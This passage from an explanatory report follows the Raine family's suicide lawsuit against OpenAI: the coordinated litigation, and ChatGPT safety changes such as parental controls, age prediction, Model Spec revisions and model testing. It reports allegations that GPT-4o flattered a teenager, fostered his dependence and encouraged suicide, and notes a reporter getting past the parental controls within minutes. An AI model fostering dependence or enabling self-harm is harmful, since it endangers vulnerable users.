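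California allows broad discovery, including of inadmissible material that might lead to admissible evidence, so at least part of the request may have been permissible. But a judge can restrict discovery that is too intrusive for what it's likely to produce, and OpenAI could have learned most of what it needed by asking who knew Adam well. It's difficult to see what photographs of mourners would add. Published reports don't include a ruling on the request or whether the family complied.

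Plaintiffs in at least one other case, a suit over a murder-suicide, accused OpenAI of selectively withholding ChatGPT data, according to an Ars Technica summary carried by Feedbagel's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites terms of use violations*. The Raines are in a different position because they found Adam's conversations on his devices before they sued.

They lack OpenAI's internal records. Drafts of the Model Spec, messages between its editors, training data and test results could show who ordered the two changes and whether those people expected harm. Published reports don't show how much of this material OpenAI has handed over.

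### Thirty-three cases before one judge

The Raines are no longer litigating alone, although they tried to keep their case separate. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, helped prepare and file their original complaint but later left the case. On November 6, 2025, it and the Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, filed seven more suits against OpenAI. The two organizations then asked to have all eight cases, including the Raines', coordinated. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge manages similar lawsuits from different California courts, but the cases don't have to share a trial.

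OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the plaintiff in a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on February 3, 2026, in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which covers 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) gave the number as 13. The difference may be a case that the petitioners listed but Murphy left out because he had no information that they had given proper notice of it.

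The argument for coordination was fairly strong. The petitioners' lawyers pointed out in their memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court that all eight suits concerned GPT-4o and mostly the same defendants. They estimated that preparing for trial would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Without coordination, OpenAI's staff might have to answer the same questions several times, and judges might reach conflicting decisions. The lawyers also cited a California appeals court that had favored coordinating about 600 breast implant cases, even though those involved different manufacturers and designs.

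The Raines might have objected anyway, because they had sued ten weeks before the others and stood to lose their head start and some control over their case. The petitioners also said the harm in every case included "AI-related delusional disorder", whereas the Raines' complaint is mainly about dependence and encouragement of suicide. The petitioners' list of shared allegations included rushed testing, memory and flattery, but not the changes to OpenAI's guidance.

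OpenAI had already filed a motion to pause the proceedings, and a hearing was set for February 19. Murphy canceled the hearing as moot because his order paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, he barred discovery motions and further challenges to the pleadings. Parties that had already begun discovery still had to confer in good faith about inadequate responses. The Raines could therefore keep pressing OpenAI for documents, but couldn't ask a judge to compel their production.

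The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs on August 4, 2026, with four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. Lead lawyers usually direct the shared discovery and motions, so the Raines' guidance theory may now depend partly on how much priority the team gives it.

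The coordinated proceeding has kept growing. The Tech Justice Law Project filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and expected them to join it (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1, there were 33 coordinated cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

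Other courts may decide some of the same questions first. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, and Florida sued in June. In April, US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a federal suit over a murder-suicide, finding that the state proceedings wouldn't resolve all of its claims, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. He ruled only on where and when the case could proceed and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

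In the Raines' own case, no published report through early December 2026 describes a ruling on whether their claims are legally valid or gives a trial date. Murphy's pause was due to end once the coordination judge was in place. After that, OpenAI can challenge the claims and the Raines can seek an order for internal documents, subject to whatever schedule Schulman sets.

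## What has OpenAI changed in ChatGPT since the suit, and does it meet the complaint?

OpenAI has addressed some of the complaint's criticisms, most of them only partly. Parents can now link their account to a teenager's and may get an alert about a serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT also estimates which users are under 18, and newer models do better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests. But the parental controls are still optional, and there's no sign that OpenAI has brought back the refusal rule, which the family's lawyers treat as the most important safeguard.

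### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. As OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains, either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation, and the accounts are linked only if the other accepts. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's chats out of OpenAI's training data. Linking also turns on a filter that only the parent can switch off. It reduces graphic content, viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals.

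The alerts are more relevant to the lawsuit. OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small, specially trained team reviews what it finds. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI said it would rather raise some false alarms than stay silent. It was still working out when to call emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent.

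OpenAI has since widened the alerts. Since July 13, 2026, it has also told parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, according to an update in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch post. By late October 2026, reviewers could also alert parents to possible disordered eating, according to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. An alert names the type of concern but includes none of the conversation, and parents can't read their teenager's chats. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, OpenAI tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

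| Criticism in the amended complaint | At launch, September 2025 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls are optional | True | Still true |
| No age check before use | True; OpenAI promised age prediction | Age prediction in use; adults wrongly given the teen version can verify their age |
| No alert when a child discusses self-harm | Alerts for acute distress, after human review, on linked accounts | Much the same for self-harm, with other risks added |
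| Dangerous conversations don't end | True | OpenAI has announced this for chats fixated on violence |

The third criticism is misleading because OpenAI had announced the alerts 23 days before the lawyers filed the *First Amended Complaint*. It is accurate only if the lawyers meant an alert every time the subject comes up, which is closer to what they want a court to order.

An alert for every mention would catch more teenagers at risk but also produce many more false alarms, and some teenagers would probably unlink their accounts or use another chatbot. Human review reduces false alarms but takes time. OpenAI doesn't promise in its launch post or help page how quickly reviewers will act, and it warns on the help page that the alerts aren't real-time monitoring.

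The criticism that the controls are optional is stronger. A parent has to know that the controls exist, and a teenager who wants to hide something has a reason to decline the invitation to link accounts. If the controls had existed and Adam's parents had linked his account, the 23 messages that moderation software scored above 90 percent would have been obvious candidates for review, but without a link, OpenAI would have had no parent to alert.

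According to the amended complaint, a Washington Post reporter got past the controls within minutes. OpenAI had warned at launch that the safeguards weren't foolproof.

### Age prediction and the teen version

When OpenAI launched the controls, it said it was building a system to predict whether a user was under 18 and apply teen settings automatically. On December 18, OpenAI said in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that it was in the early stages of rolling this out. If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teen settings, and adults can prove their age to remove them.

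This partly answers the complaint, because the protections no longer depend on a parent finding the right menu or a teenager giving an honest age. Adam had asked ChatGPT about schoolwork and the rules for teenage drivers, so a system that used such clues might well have identified him as a minor. But the system only predicts age, and the family wants OpenAI to verify it and require parents' consent. A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult still gets the adult version without showing any proof. We'd need to know how often that happens to judge how much of the gap remains.

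OpenAI introduced a separate "ChatGPT for Teens" experience in August 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). Less than two months later, the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it, found that it failed in five key areas, and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026). Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on the parental controls, and one of its directors called them "a good starting point" in the launch post, so the group doesn't oppose OpenAI reflexively.

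### The new models

OpenAI also changed which model answers sensitive messages. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, the company announced a plan to send these messages to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. It was testing this by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models for individual messages within a chat. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get an answer from GPT-5 when the conversation turned to an emotional topic.

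On October 3, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) on October 27, five days after the Raines amended their complaint. It estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

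The results for suicide and self-harm came from several kinds of measurement:

- In real use, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines had become 65 percent less common.
- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, OpenAI's automated grading scored the new model at 91 percent, against 77 percent for the GPT-5 version of August.
- Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52 percent fewer undesired answers than from GPT-4o.
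- On a set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable.

Only the clinicians' comparison involves the model Adam used, and it is the closest thing here to an outside check. But the clinicians came from a network that OpenAI assembled, whose members also wrote ideal answers and advised the company on its approach. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the ratings depend a good deal on who gives them.

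The results are still decent evidence of improvement, since they are consistent and OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases. Common Sense Media (2025), which independently tested ChatGPT and three rivals, also found that responses to explicit suicide and self-harm content had improved significantly, but it judged all four unsafe for supporting teenagers with the full range of mental health conditions. A score of 91 percent also means that about one reply in eleven still fell short in OpenAI's difficult tests.

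A later change deals more directly with what allegedly went wrong in Adam's case, where warning signs built up over months. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on May 14, describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger and that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious risks. In its internal tests, safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50 percent within long conversations and by 39 percent across separate ones. The announcement doesn't include the starting rates, so we can't tell how many failures remain.

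The lawyers also complained in October 2025 that OpenAI hadn't withdrawn GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

### The expert council and Altman's announcement

OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025. The lawyers object that none of its eight members specialized in suicide prevention or acute mental health care. OpenAI says its separate network of clinicians includes psychiatrists and psychologists with expertise in suicide prevention. If so, the gap on the council is less serious. Neither group appears to have the power to block a release, and that power would be a better test of a group's influence than its members' specialties.

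On October 14, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health. He said the company had since "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax the restrictions in most cases. A new version would have more of the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o, for users who wanted them, and OpenAI would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December.

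The family's lawyers objected that OpenAI had never made ChatGPT restrictive and hadn't mitigated the risks, since minors could still use GPT-4o. In their *News Alert*, they said the plan would further weaken safety protections and deepen users' emotional bonds with the chatbot.

The objection about emotional bonds is reasonable, though Altman didn't say that OpenAI would relax its rules on self-harm, and the erotica was for adults only. The family blames Adam's dependence partly on GPT-4o's warmth, and before OpenAI had published the test results, Altman promised to bring back some of that model's personality. His claim to have mitigated the problem was also stronger than those results supported.

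### Later versions of the Model Spec

In the same *News Alert*, the lawyers wrote that the guidelines in place when Adam died "remain unchanged today". OpenAI revised them on October 27, 2025, five days after the amended complaint. It kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level of authority and extended the supportive approach to indirect signs of danger, such as a user writing that everyone would be better off without them. A new section, "Respect real-world ties", bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human contact. This is close to the conduct the family alleges, that ChatGPT drew Adam away from the people around him.

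But the lawyers were right about the passage they criticize most. The October 2025 mental-health guidance still has the wording they quote from February, including the instruction that the assistant "should never change or quit the conversation".

In December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and encourage teenagers to seek support offline. If a teenager is in imminent danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or crisis resources. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

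The current Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganized the document around five values, including harm minimization. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar to the previous version in philosophy and in practice. That comparison covers the whole document, so it is only weak evidence about any one sentence on self-harm. But OpenAI's account of its policy in May 2026 also suggests continuity. Under that policy, ChatGPT should refuse the harmful request, try to calm the situation, and guide the user toward support.

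### Refusing information and ending contact

The family mainly objects that all these changes are secondary, because OpenAI hasn't restored the rule that "barred ChatGPT from engaging with users about self-harm". But ChatGPT can refuse to give harmful information without ending the conversation. The two sides largely agree that it should refuse, but disagree about what it should do next.

The lawyers' best support is an open letter that a group of clinicians published on September 17, 2025. As quoted in the complaint, the letter recommends that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs, then directing them to someone they trust and to the 988 line.

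Restoring the old refusal rule word for word wouldn't satisfy the clinicians either, because its sample refusal had no helpline and didn't suggest talking to anyone. But the letter does conflict with OpenAI's guidance. In October 2025, OpenAI still marked the "not a therapist" referral as a violation, though it is very close to what the clinicians recommended. The refusal OpenAI approved for a question about methods ends with an offer to keep listening.

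Ordinary clinical advice partly supports each side. The steps that the 988 Lifeline promotes for helping a suicidal person include asking directly, being there, keeping them safe, connecting them with support and following up. Abruptly ending contact fits badly with that advice, and someone who has just confided in a chatbot may take it as one more rejection. But the advice is written for human helpers, who can remove a danger, call for help or check on someone the next day. A chatbot mostly can't do these things, which is a good reason for it to hand the person over to someone who can.

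Research hasn't settled whether a brief referral or a longer supportive conversation is safer for users at risk. The model in the Sentio study that pulled back from these users often failed to name specific resources, so withdrawing doesn't guarantee a good referral. OpenAI's tests measure whether replies match its guidelines, so a reply that continues the conversation can score well whether or not it makes the user safer. A better study would compare how many users contacted another person after each kind of response.

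Until there is such evidence, whether the model should keep talking or hand the user over probably depends on how reliable it is. Continuing to talk is safer if the model keeps refusing harmful requests and directing the person to other people. GPT-4o's failures in multi-turn tests are a strong argument that it should have handed users over sooner. The argument is weaker for a model that stays reliable in long conversations, though OpenAI's evidence that its newer models are reliable in this way comes mostly from its own tests.

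OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations fixated on violence, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). This undercuts any argument that ending a chat is technically impractical, and it's a better precedent for the family than ChatGPT's copyright refusals. But it doesn't show that OpenAI should do the same with suicidal users, because cutting off someone who threatens others may protect those people, while cutting off a suicidal user leaves the person in danger without the conversation.
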